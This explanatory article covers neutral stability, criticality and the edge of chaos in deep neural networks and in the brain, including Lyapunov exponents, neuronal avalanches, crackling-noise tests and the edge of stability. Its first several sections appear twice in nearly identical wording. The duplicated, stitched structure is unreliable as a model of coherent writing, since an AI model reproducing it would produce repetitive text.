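# Neutral Stability, the Edge of Chaos and the Depth of Artificial Neural Networks

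## What do neutral stability, criticality and the edge of chaos mean?

Neutral stability is the condition in which a small disturbance to a network's activity neither grows nor shrinks, on average, as the network passes it on. Neuroscientists use the term for circuits that transmit a pattern of firing from one group of nerve cells to the next. In *Neutral stability, rate propagation, and critical branching in feedforward networks*, Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown (2012) explain that under neutral stability, two input patterns stay about as far apart as they started. The better-known critical brain hypothesis, a related idea, holds that the brain operates at or near a transition between two regimes of activity. The "edge of chaos" is another related idea. The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase in the late 1980s, around the time of Christopher Langton's experiments with cellular automata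 (grids of cells that update by simple rules). Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have since doubted how general the idea is.

Deep artificial neural networks also pass signals through many stages, sometimes hundreds, so there too the signal may not survive to the end.

### Networks and how they learn

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The tanh curve squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The ReLU curve leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues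 (2023), in *Neural networks*, write layer l as

xₗ = φ(hₗ), with hₗ = Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ

where xₗ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the layer before, Wₗ the table of weights, bₗ the biases, hₗ the inputs to the neurons and φ the activation function.

Training starts from random weights and biases, called the initialization. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss scores its errors. A procedure called backpropagation then works backward from the output, one layer at a time, to calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight, normally by a small step, in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is proportional to the weight's gradient, so a weight barely changes if its gradient is near zero and changes drastically if its gradient is enormous.

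### Following a small difference through the layers

Suppose someone changes the input by a tiny amount δx₀. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat the layers as time steps and follow the change to layer L:

δx_L = D_L W_L … D₂W₂D₁W₁ δx₀ = J δx₀

Each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the activation function at each neuron's current input. The product J is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. A tanh neuron has slope 1 at zero and slope near 0 far from zero, so a neuron with a large input passes on almost none of a small change in that input. The Jacobian stretches small changes in some directions and shrinks them in others, and its singular values are the stretch factors.

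The Lyapunov exponent turns the total stretch into an average rate per layer:

λ = (1/L) ln(|δx_L| / |δx₀|)

The difference shrinks when λ is negative and grows when λ is positive. Neutral stability means λ is zero. The largest exponent uses the Jacobian's largest singular value in place of the ratio.

Now the example. Take a layer that multiplies a small difference by 0.95. After 10 such layers 0.60 of the difference is left, which sounds harmless. After 100 layers 0.006 of it is left. A factor of 1.05 gives 1.63 times the difference after 10 layers and 131 times after 100, and a factor of exactly 1.00 gives back what went in. The exponents are −0.051, 0.049 and 0. (The theory of random networks usually tracks the squared distance instead, whose growth factor χ1 would be about 0.90, 1.10 and 1.00 here.)

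The gradient also shrinks or grows from layer to layer because, as Storm and colleagues show, the error signal travels backward through the same weights and slopes that carried the difference forward. At 0.95 per layer, the error signal that reaches the start of a 100-layer network is about 0.006 of its size at the end, so the early layers hardly learn. At 1.05 it is 131 times larger, and a step that suits the last layers is far too big for the first ones. These effects matter little in a shallow network, but the room for error narrows with depth. To keep the total change within a factor of about 2.7 either way, 100 layers need a per-layer factor between roughly 0.99 and 1.01, and 1,000 layers need one between roughly 0.999 and 1.001.

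The example is simplified, because real layers do not stretch every difference equally and the figure of 131 holds only while the difference stays small, since tanh outputs cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. A disturbance also need not keep its size when the factor is exactly 1.00. *Not One, but Many Critical States* (Gross, 2021) works through the simplest case, a single quantity near its resting level. Away from the balance point, a disturbance shrinks or grows exponentially. At the balance point, the leading term vanishes and the next one determines the change, so a disturbance in one direction fades like 1/t. In the paper's illustration, after 10 units of time 0.005% of the disturbance remains in the ordinary system and 9% in the balanced one. A disturbance in the other direction grows and carries the system away, so in this simplest case the balanced state has a long memory but is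 unstable.

A trained network has no single exponent either. Storm and colleagues trained a network of 16 layers with 20 neurons each to recognize handwritten digits, then calculated the largest exponent separately for each image. Typical digits had very small or negative exponents. Images near the border between two classes had larger positive ones, and the network misclassified those images more often. Positive exponents are expected there because somewhere between a 4 and a 9 a small change in the picture has to change the answer, so a good classifier can't be neutrally stable everywhere.

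### Activity, differences and gradients

"Criticality" means being at the boundary between two kinds of collective behavior. The term is nearly useless unless the boundary is specified, because people use it for at least three different ones.

Most brain researchers who use the word have activity in mind: does firing die out or spread? They measure it with the branching ratio, the average number of neurons active in one step or layer divided by the number active in the one before. For layers, Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown average the ratio over layers, trials and inputs:

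m = average of Sₗ / Sₗ₋₁

where Sₗ is the number of neurons firing in layer l. (Many papers write σ for m.) Below 1 the activity dies after a few layers whatever the input was. Above 1 it climbs until nearly every neuron fires, and again the output reveals little about the input. Near 1, bursts of every size can occur, the neuronal avalanches of the brain literature. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) uses this boundary when it argues that deep networks learn best between dying and self-sustaining activity.

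The edge of chaos is the boundary between an ordered phase, in which the network draws two nearby signals together, and a chaotic phase, in which it drives them apart. The Lyapunov exponent is zero at this boundary. Whether gradients vanish or explode on the way back to the early layers is a separate question.

People understandably treat these ideas as the same. In a tanh network without biases, an input of zero produces zero activity in every layer, so the activity of any other signal is its distance from the zero signal. If activity dies out, the differences between signals shrink. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) study such a network, vary a single factor that scales all the weights, and treat a branching parameter of 1 and a Lyapunov exponent of 0 as one critical point, which is reasonable for that network.

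Biases break the link between steady activity and preserved differences between inputs. A bias feeds its neuron the same amount whatever the input, so a network with large biases and small weights can stay active while the difference between any two inputs shrinks to nothing, leaving it with the same strong response to every input. Neuroscientists know the same problem from circuits with outside input. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, a study of cultured neurons, writes the expected activity at the next step as mN(t) + h, where N(t) is the current number of active neurons and h is the outside drive.

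## What do neutral stability, criticality and the edge of chaos mean?

Neutral stability is the condition in which a small disturbance to a network's activity neither grows nor shrinks, on average, as the network passes it on. Neuroscientists use the term for circuits that pass a pattern of firing from one group of nerve cells to the next. Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown (2012) explain in *Neutral stability, rate propagation, and critical branching in feedforward networks* that two input patterns stay about as far apart as they started. The critical brain hypothesis, a related and better-known idea, holds that the brain operates at or near a transition between two regimes of activity. The "edge of chaos" is another related idea. The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase in the late 1980s, around the time of Christopher Langton's experiments with cellular automata (grids of cells that update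 by simple rules). Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have since doubted how general the idea is.

Deep artificial neural networks also pass signals through many stages, sometimes hundreds, so they too may lose a signal along the way.

### Networks and how they learn

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The tanh curve squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The ReLU curve leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, write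 layer l as

xₗ = φ(hₗ), with hₗ = Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ

where xₗ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the layer before, Wₗ the table of weights, bₗ the biases, hₗ the inputs to the neurons and φ the activation function.

Training starts from random weights and biases, called the initialization. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss scores its errors. Backpropagation then works backward from the output, one layer at a time, to calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight by a small multiple of its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight therefore barely moves if its gradient is near zero and moves a long way if its gradient is enormous.

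### Following a small difference through the layers

Suppose someone changes the input by a tiny amount δx₀. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat the layers as time steps and follow the change to layer L:

δx_L = D_L W_L … D₂W₂D₁W₁ δx₀ = J δx₀

Each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the activation function at each neuron's current input. The product J is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. A tanh neuron has slope 1 at zero and slope near 0 far from zero, so a neuron with a large positive or negative input passes on almost none of a small change. The Jacobian stretches small changes in some directions and shrinks them in others, and its singular values are the stretch factors.

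The Lyapunov exponent turns the total stretch into an average rate per layer:

λ = (1/L) ln(|δx_L| / |δx₀|)

The difference shrinks when λ is negative and grows when λ is positive, and λ = 0 is neutral stability. The largest exponent uses the Jacobian's largest singular value in place of the ratio.

Now take a layer that multiplies a small difference by 0.95. After 10 such layers 0.60 of the difference is left, which sounds harmless. After 100 layers 0.006 of it is left. A factor of 1.05 gives 1.63 times the difference after 10 layers and 131 times after 100, and a factor of exactly 1.00 gives back what went in. The exponents are −0.051, 0.049 and 0. (The theory of random networks usually tracks the squared distance instead, whose growth factor χ1 would be about 0.90, 1.10 and 1.00 here.)

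The gradient also shrinks or grows from layer to layer because, as Storm and colleagues show, the error signal travels backward through the same weights and slopes that carried the difference forward. At a factor of 0.95 per layer, the error signal that reaches the start of a 100-layer network is about 0.006 of its size at the end, so the early layers hardly learn. At 1.05 it is 131 times larger, and a step that suits the last layers is far too big for the first ones. These effects don't matter in a shallow network, but the range of workable per-layer factors narrows with depth. To keep the total change within a factor of about 2.7 either way, 100 layers need a per-layer factor between roughly 0.99 and 1.01, and 1,000 layers need one between 0.999 and 1.001.

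The example is simplified, because real layers do not stretch every difference equally, and the 131 holds only while the difference stays small, since tanh outputs cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. Even at exactly 1.00, a difference need not keep its size. Gross (2021), in *Not One, but Many Critical States*, analyzes the simplest case, a single quantity near its resting level. Away from the balance point, a disturbance shrinks or grows exponentially. At the balance point, the leading term vanishes and the next one determines what happens, so a disturbance in one direction fades only like 1/t. In his illustration, after 10 units of time the ordinary system keeps 0.005% of the disturbance and the balanced one 9%. A disturbance in the other direction grows and carries the system away, so the balanced state has a long memory but is itself precarious.

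A trained network's exponent also depends on the input. Storm and colleagues trained a network of 16 layers with 20 neurons each to recognize handwritten digits, then calculated the largest exponent for each image. Typical digits had very small or negative exponents. Images near the border between two classes had larger positive ones, and the network misclassified those images more often. This is to be expected, because somewhere between a 4 and a 9 a small change in the picture has to change the answer, so a network that was neutrally stable everywhere would classify poorly.

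### Activity, differences and gradients

"Criticality" means being at the boundary between two kinds of collective behavior, and the word is close to useless until someone names the boundary.

Many brain researchers have activity in mind: firing either dies out or spreads. They measure it with the branching ratio, the average number of neurons active in one step or layer divided by the number active in the one before. For layers, Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown average the ratio over layers, trials and inputs:

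m = average of Sₗ / Sₗ₋₁

where Sₗ is the number of neurons firing in layer l. (Many papers write σ for m.) Below 1 the activity dies after a few layers whatever the input was. Above 1 it climbs until nearly every neuron fires, and again the output reveals little about the input. Near 1, bursts of widely varying size can occur, the neuronal avalanches of the brain literature. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) uses this boundary when it argues that deep networks learn best between dying and self-sustaining activity.

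The edge of chaos concerns differences between signals. It separates an ordered phase, in which the network draws two nearby signals together, from a chaotic phase, in which it drives them apart. Whether gradients vanish or explode on their way back to the early layers is a separate question.

People understandably conflate these ideas. In a tanh network without biases, a silent input produces silence at every layer, so the activity of any other signal is its distance from the silent one. If activity dies out, differences between signals shrink too. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, study such a network, vary one factor that scales all the weights, and treat a branching parameter of 1 and a Lyapunov exponent of 0 as the same critical point, which is reasonable for that network.

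In a network with biases, steady activity does not mean that differences between inputs persist. A bias feeds its neuron the same amount whatever the input, so a network with large biases and small weights can stay active while the difference between any two inputs fades to nothing. Outside input can make activity in brain circuits similarly misleading. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, a study of cultured neurons, models the expected activity at the next step as mN(t) + h, where N(t) is the current number of active neurons and h is the outside drive. With m = 0.9 and h = 5, activity settles at 50 neurons. Dividing one step's count by the last would then give 1, wrongly suggesting that each active neuron activates one other on average, when the true figure is 0.9. In a tanh network with very strong weights, activity also stays steady, because the tanh function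 limits it, but small differences between inputs keep growing.

So it matters how one measures activity in a network whose neurons output numbers instead of firing. Vock and Meisel divide the mean absolute output of the last layer by that of the input, a ratio that a bias can inflate. Their *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) switches to how much each neuron's output varies across a batch of images, so a neuron with the same output for every image counts as inactive. This measure is better, but it partly measures differences between responses to different images. Both measures compare the last layer with the input, so activity that grows 5% per layer for 100 layers scores 131, whereas the usual layer-by-layer ratio is 1.05.

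In models of real neurons, a network can reach avalanche criticality without being at the edge of chaos. Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, simulated 128 spiking neurons and strengthened the connections until the bursts of activity passed the standard tests for avalanche criticality. At the edge of chaos, the largest Lyapunov exponent would have crossed from negative to positive, but it was positive throughout, at 17.8 per second both below and at the critical point and 16.4 above it. The chaos came from inside the individual neurons, one of which was chaotic even in isolation. This limits what the result implies for artificial networks, whose neurons have no internal dynamics, and Kanders and Stoop note that the studies that found both transitions together had used simpler units. Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017), in *Robust transformations of firing patterns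 for neural networks*, varied the wiring and the neurons and again found one avalanche critical point that was not at the edge of chaos.

Dahmen, Grün and colleagues (2019) found the reverse case in macaque motor cortex. In *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics*, they recorded 155 neurons and saw no large bursts in their summed activity. But the correlations between pairs of neurons, though near zero on average, varied widely, and from that spread they calculated that the circuit is just short of instability. This inference relies on a network model and on an estimate that there were at least 10,000 neurons under the electrodes. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) distinguishes the two kinds of criticality by how many patterns of activity are close to becoming unstable.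 In avalanche criticality, only the overall level of activity is close to the threshold, while at the edge of instability many patterns are close to it at once. A network could in principle be in both states.

Gradients match differences more closely, since both depend on the Jacobian, but not exactly. In mean square, a random forward disturbance grows by the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of inputs, and a random backward signal grows by the same sum divided by the number of outputs. The two growth factors are equal when the widths are equal, but with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs they differ by a factor of 100. Gabrié and colleagues also point out that the edge of chaos fixes only the mean squared singular value at 1, and that the largest one can still grow in proportion to depth. Finally, the update to a weight is the error signal multiplied by the activity of the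 sending neuron, so the weights leaving an inactive layer don't change even if the error signal reaches them at full strength.

### The edge of stability is something else

The "edge of stability" is a similar-sounding phrase from optimization, and it concerns the steps of training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the "sharpness" of the loss during training, meaning its largest curvature in any direction the weights can move. In a one-dimensional bowl with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each jump lands farther away. The steps start to diverge when the curvature exceeds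 2/η.

Textbooks advise keeping the sharpness below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises to 2/η during training and then hovers there or just above, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but still falls over longer stretches. A small enough step size avoids the edge but slows training. In one of their comparisons, such a step size took 3,700 steps, against 1,000 for a larger one. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls the phenomenon well established and finds that the choice of optimizer matters only near the edge and on it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large learning rates can first push the sharpness down before it climbs back to 2/η.

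The edge of stability and the edge of chaos both involve repeated multiplication by a factor whose size may exceed 1. At the edge of stability, the multiplication repeats over training steps, an error in the weights is what grows, and the relevant matrix holds second derivatives of the loss. The two boundaries are defined independently, and a network can reach the edge of stability whether its signals are ordered, critical or chaotic.

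### Target, description or resemblance?

Vock and Meisel (2025) make the strongest claim for the practical value of neutral stability, arguing that moving networks toward the balance point should become a design principle. The claim can be tested, because if it is right, networks deliberately moved there should train faster or perform better than networks built by ordinary means.

Neutral stability might instead describe networks that already work, even if no one aimed for it. Storm and colleagues started small networks on the shrinking side, at balance and on the growing side, and training centered the exponents of all three around zero. Training does not always do this, so builders cannot rely on it to produce neutral stability. In Vock and Meisel's 2026 experiments, ordinary gradient training on handwritten digits steadily pushed networks with nine hidden layers toward positive exponents,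 and those networks had the highest accuracy. A rule that held the exponents near zero made the networks less accurate.

Brains and deep networks may merely resemble each other here. Gross's mathematics of a small disturbance applies to epidemics as well as brains, so finding the same balance point in two systems is weak evidence that it serves the same function in both.

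## Do brains operate near a critical point?

The critical brain hypothesis usually places cortex at the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads, where the branching ratio is 1. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, trace the idea to a 1994 proposal that neural networks should organize themselves into a critical state. Experimenters began studying it seriously after 2003, when John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex had the sizes that theory predicts at that boundary. Wilting and Priesemann described the experimental results as still contradictory after thousands of studies.

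### What Beggs and Plenz recorded

Beggs and Plenz kept seven slices of rat cortex alive in culture for about four weeks, each on a grid of 60 electrodes spaced 0.2 millimeters apart. They recorded for 70 hours in all, without stimulating the tissue. Each electrode picked up the local field potential, the summed electrical signal of the many cells around it. They treated each electrode, rather than each neuron, as a unit, and counted it as active whenever its signal dipped sharply below its noise level.

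They then cut the recordings into time bins of about 4 milliseconds. A neuronal avalanche is a run of consecutive bins with at least one active electrode in each, and an empty bin before and after. If the counts in successive bins are 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, the avalanche has size 6 and duration 3. The probabilities of the sizes S and durations D roughly followed power laws:

P(S) ∝ S^(−τs), with τs = 1.5

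P(D) ∝ D^(−τd), with τd close to 2 before long durations became rarer still

With an exponent of 1.5, avalanches of size 10 are 32 times rarer than avalanches of size 1, and avalanches of size 60 are 465 times rarer. A culture that produces 10,000 single-electrode avalanches an hour would produce about 21 that reach all 60 electrodes. If frequency instead fell exponentially, by a factor of e for every five additional electrodes, an avalanche that large would occur about once in 13 hours. A power-law distribution has no typical size, so physicists call it scale-free.

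Two tests supported the result. When Beggs and Plenz left out some of the electrodes, the power law ended at a smaller avalanche size, as it should if only the size of the array limited it. When they blocked inhibition with the drug picrotoxin, the power law gave way to a mixture of tiny bursts and ones that spread across the whole array, as in epileptic tissue. They also measured the branching ratio directly and got 1.04 for avalanches that started at a single electrode and 0.90 for those that started at several.

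### Why a branching ratio of 1 gives these exponents

*Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) explains neuronal avalanches with a simple branching process. In one version, each active neuron activates two others with probability p and none otherwise, so the branching ratio m is 2p and the critical point is at p = 1/2.

Let Q(t) be the probability that an avalanche is still going after t steps. To last t + 1 steps, the first neuron must activate two others, and at least one of them must start a chain that lasts t steps:

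Q(t+1) = p [1 − (1 − Q(t))²], which at p = 1/2 is Q(t) − Q(t)²/2

So Q loses Q²/2 at each step, and for large t the solution is about 2/t. The probability of ending at exactly step t is that loss, about 2/t², which gives τd = 2. (The 1/t is the same slow fading that Gross found for a disturbance at the balance point.)

We can derive the distribution of avalanche sizes by examining the active neurons one at a time and counting those still waiting to be examined. The count starts at 1. Each examined neuron leaves the count and adds either two neurons or none with equal chance, so the count rises or falls by 1, and the avalanche ends when it reaches zero. After S steps the count has spread over a range of about √S, so the chance that it is at zero is proportional to 1/√S, if we include paths that reached zero earlier and continued. Only one in S of these paths reaches zero for the first time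 at step S, so the probability of an avalanche of size S is proportional to S^(−3/2).

Below p = 1/2, the tally falls on average and large avalanches become exponentially rare. Above p = 1/2, some avalanches never end, or in real tissue end only when they have spread through all of it.

The match depends on the width of the time bin. *Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state* points out that in Beggs and Plenz's data the size exponent falls from 2 to 1.2 as the bin widens from 1 to 16 milliseconds. Beggs and Plenz used the average interval between events on the array, which is reasonable but not dictated by theory. In a textbook critical system, long pauses separate the avalanches, so the bin width should hardly matter.

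### The crackling-noise relation

By the late 2010s, researchers wanted a stricter test of criticality. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, explained in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". He relied instead on a relation between exponents, at that time "the only true signature of criticality". The relation comes from the physics of crackling noise, the irregular bursts that paper gives off when crumpled.

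The relation needs a third exponent, γ, which describes how average size grows with duration: avalanches that last D bins have an average size proportional to D^γ. At criticality,

(τd − 1)/(τs − 1) = γ

To see why, suppose that every avalanche of duration D has a size close to D^γ. The avalanches that last longer than D are then the same ones that grow larger than D^γ. The share lasting longer than D falls as D^(−(τd−1)), and the share larger than D^γ falls as D^(−γ(τs−1)). These shares must be equal, so τd − 1 = γ(τs − 1).

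For the branching process, the relation gives (2 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 2, so an avalanche that lasts twice as long is four times as large on average. If a recording has τs = 1.8 and τd = 2.0, the predicted γ is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. The experimenter then fits γ directly from a plot of average size against duration. The recording passes the test if the fitted value is near 1.25, but fails if it is 1.7.

Real recordings often pass this test, but with a γ well below the branching process's value of 2. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2024), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, report that τs and τd vary between 1.5 and about 3 across recordings, while the predicted and fitted γ both stay between about 1.1 and 1.3. Defenders of the hypothesis attribute the difference to electrodes reaching only a small share of neurons. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations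 Experimentally Observed in the Brain* accounts for the observed exponents with critical models in which only some of the neurons are observed.

### Power laws from hidden inputs

The crackling-noise relation can be derived from power laws and a tight link between avalanche size and duration, without assuming a critical point. A system that is not near a critical point could therefore, in principle, also satisfy it.

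Morrell and colleagues showed that slowly varying hidden inputs can also produce avalanches that pass the stricter test. They simulated 1,024 neurons driven by five hidden inputs that varied slowly and at random. The neurons had no connections between them, so the true branching ratio was zero. The avalanches had τs = 1.89 and τd = 2.11, and the predicted and fitted values of γ were both 1.24. With a single hidden input, the simulation failed the test when the input varied at the same speed as the five in a comparison run (a predicted 0.83 against a fitted value of about 1.7), but passed when the input varied slowly enough. Roughly, a slow input moves the population through quiet and busy periods, each with its own typical avalanche size, and the combined distribution looks as if it had no typical size.

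The objection is strongest for living animals, where every region receives input from the rest of the brain. A slice in a dish has no such input, and *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* notes that drugs that disrupt communication between neurons rapidly destroy the power law there. But Morrell and colleagues leave open where the hidden inputs come from. They could be large fluctuations in the circuit's own activity, in which case the objection could apply to slices too.

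In an interview, Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, the physicist Woodrow Shew says that criticality requires both scale-invariant activity and a boundary where changing the system's parameters abruptly changes its behavior. The hidden-input model lacks such a boundary because its activity is scale-invariant over a broad range of settings. Recordings from undisturbed tissue can't settle whether there is a boundary, so experiments with drugs are more useful than measuring another set of exponents from such recordings.

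Such experiments can also expose bad tests of criticality. In *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) examined a peak in the "specific heat" of a statistical model fitted to neural activity, which other researchers had used as separate evidence of criticality. They used 15 recordings of cultured rat cortex: five untreated, five with excitation reduced and five with inhibition blocked. The peak was missing with excitation reduced but as strong with inhibition blocked as in the untreated cultures, so it cannot be used to distinguish a critical circuit from an overexcited one.

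### What the electrodes miss

Measurement can make a circuit look more or less critical than it is. Neighboring electrodes pick up some of the same cells, so several of them may register a single event. *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* simulates this overlap for several kinds of network activity, and all except purely independent firing produce very similar power laws. Recording individual neurons avoids this overlap.

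But such recordings reach only a small fraction of the cells, and missing neurons bias the result the other way. If an avalanche passes through unrecorded cells partway through, it appears in the data as two shorter avalanches. Srinivasan, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024, *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality*) studied a simulated network known to be critical and found that observing only some of its neurons distorts how avalanche size scales with duration. So when researchers find that living brains are slightly subcritical, meaning just on the side where activity dies out, the cause could be the brains themselves or the incomplete sampling.

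Avalanches are also weak evidence for the edge of chaos, since simulations by Kanders and Stoop and by Kanders and colleagues produced avalanche criticality without it. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* provides more relevant evidence for neutral stability, reporting that many regions of the mouse brain lie close to the edge of instability. Someone who wants to model artificial networks on the brain would need evidence about stability rather than avalanches.

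### What a critical brain would gain

Dynamic range is the span between the weakest stimulus a circuit responds to and the strongest it can still distinguish from stronger ones. Below the boundary, the response to a weak stimulus dies out. Above it, the circuit's own activity masks weak stimuli, and moderate ones already produce the maximum response. Dynamic range should therefore be widest near the boundary, and an experiment on cultured rat cortex supports this. In 2009 Shew, Plenz and coworkers used drugs to shift the balance of excitation and inhibition in the cultures, and dynamic range was widest in those whose avalanches followed the power law.

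In 2003, Beggs and Plenz's evidence on information transmission came only from a simulation. They fed every possible on-off pattern into networks of three or four layers with 6 to 14 units each. The output carried the most information about the input at a branching ratio of about 1.1, and this optimum moved toward 1.04 as the layers grew. In 2011, Shew, Plenz and coworkers found a similar peak in cultures. The simulated networks were very shallow, though, and later models of layered circuits complicate the picture.

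The argument that brains are more sensitive near a critical point is mostly mathematical. If the branching ratio is m and outside input activates h neurons per step, activity settles at h/(1 − m). Raising h by 1 adds 2 active neurons at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. But activity also takes longer to settle near the critical point, about 100 steps at m = 0.99, so a circuit that has to react quickly would do better farther from it. *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* extends the argument to models with only a few variables, in which information processing peaks where the model's behavior changes qualitatively.

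Hengen now emphasizes the link between criticality and learning. He told Middlebrooks about recordings from young ferrets that watched the same moving pattern for hours. The closer an animal's visual cortex was to criticality beforehand, the more its neurons' preferences shifted toward the pattern, with an R² of 0.99. He also said that mice learned complex tasks, such as hunting cockroaches, in about a fifth of the usual time after his laboratory manipulated their sleep to bring them closer to criticality. His postdoc had not yet published the mouse work. An R² of 0.99 is rare in biology, and both results need to be replicated by other laboratories.

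### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Hengen and Shew made the strongest case for the hypothesis in a 2025 review in *Neuron*. *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* covers 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and attributes the long controversy to a single methodological choice unrelated to the underlying activity. They argue that development, plasticity and sleep all return the brain to criticality. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen goes further and describes Alzheimer's disease as a gradual loss of criticality.

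They also changed the question from whether a brain is critical to how far from criticality it is. An old criticism was that no living thing could hold itself at an exact mathematical point. Shew replies that a brain has thousands of relevant parameters, so the critical states fill a large region, and that the benefits of criticality fade gradually outside it. This is a good reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Hengen accepts that motor cortex does not look critical when a rat presses a lever it has already pressed 25,000 times, and explains that a fully learned task doesn't need criticality. When recordings from awake mice seemed to contradict the hypothesis, one researcher suggested to Quanta Magazine (2019) that the animals might have slept badly. Either explanation may be right, but it supports the theory only if someone predicts, before recording, when an animal will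 move away from criticality and by how much.

Researchers have not settled whether brains operate near a critical point. In November 2026, Erdi and Ribeiro introduced eight new articles in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*. They called the idea influential "yet continuously debated" and still listed what would count as definitive evidence among the difficult questions. In one of those articles, Li and colleagues held a network's dynamics fixed and found that the choice of time bins and signal processing were enough to heavily distort its scaling exponents.

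The October 2026 preprint *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* suggests that there may be no single answer for the whole brain. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) imaged thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and used a factorization method to separate avalanches that overlapped in time. They found several overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. Those linked to arousal were nearest to it, and their avalanches spread widely. They used calcium imaging, which follows a slow chemical trace of firing, so the distortions that Li and colleagues measured are a concern here too. If the finding holds, though, one branching ratio for a whole region averages over circuits that behave differently, and the brain is no precedent for tuning every part of a network to the same value.

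## Can layered networks of model neurons carry a signal?

Avalanche recordings show how activity spreads through tissue, but not whether a signal that enters at one end can still be read at the other. Neuroscientists have studied that question with feedforward networks, in which each layer of neurons sends its output only to the next. The signal is usually a firing rate. A stronger stimulus makes the first layer fire more, and the later layers should increase their firing in proportion. People can categorize a complex scene in as little as 150 milliseconds, as van Rossum, Turrigiano and Nelson (2002) point out in *Fast Propagation of Firing Rates through Layered Networks of Noisy Neurons*, and the activity has to cross many stages in that time. No stage has time to count one neuron's spikes for long, but a stage with many neurons can count across all of them at once.

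This only works if the neurons fire more or less independently, because twenty neurons that always fire together carry no more information in their spike count than one neuron does. But neurons in the same layer share many of their inputs, so they tend to reach their thresholds together. Their spikes then arrive at the next layer in a tighter burst, which makes that layer fire even more nearly in unison. After a few layers, either almost every neuron fires or none does. A chain of layers that passes on such volleys is called a synfire chain, a term Moshe Abeles introduced in 1982.

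### Rates or volleys

Alex Reyes tested this on living cells in 2003. He stimulated a neuron from rat cortex many times, recorded its output each time, and treated the recordings as the output of a whole layer. He then used them to build the input for the next layer, for which he used the same neuron again. *Synchrony-dependent Propagation of Neural Signals in In Vitro Networks* reports that firing became progressively more synchronous from layer to layer under a wide range of network configurations. The synchronous activity still carried frequency information, and Reyes suggested that synchrony might be how the nervous system transmits signals. A commentary that year, *Synchrony is stubborn in feedforward cortical networks*, drew a similar conclusion.

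Nowotny and Huerta (2003), in *Explaining synchrony in feedforward networks*, showed that much simpler neurons, which are either on or off, could account for Reyes's result. In their model, almost any initial distribution of spike counts split into two groups within a few layers, one near silence and one near the maximum.

Litvak and colleagues (2003) were more pessimistic about rates. In *On the transmission of rate code in long feedforward networks*, they balanced excitation with inhibition, which might have been expected to prevent synchrony. In their simplest version, the rate in deep layers either fell to zero or settled at a fixed value, essentially independent of the input rate. A version with continuous time carried rates through a limited number of layers, but transmission failed again when synaptic potentials rose gradually, as they do in real neurons. They called the transmission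 of rates through such networks "highly unlikely".

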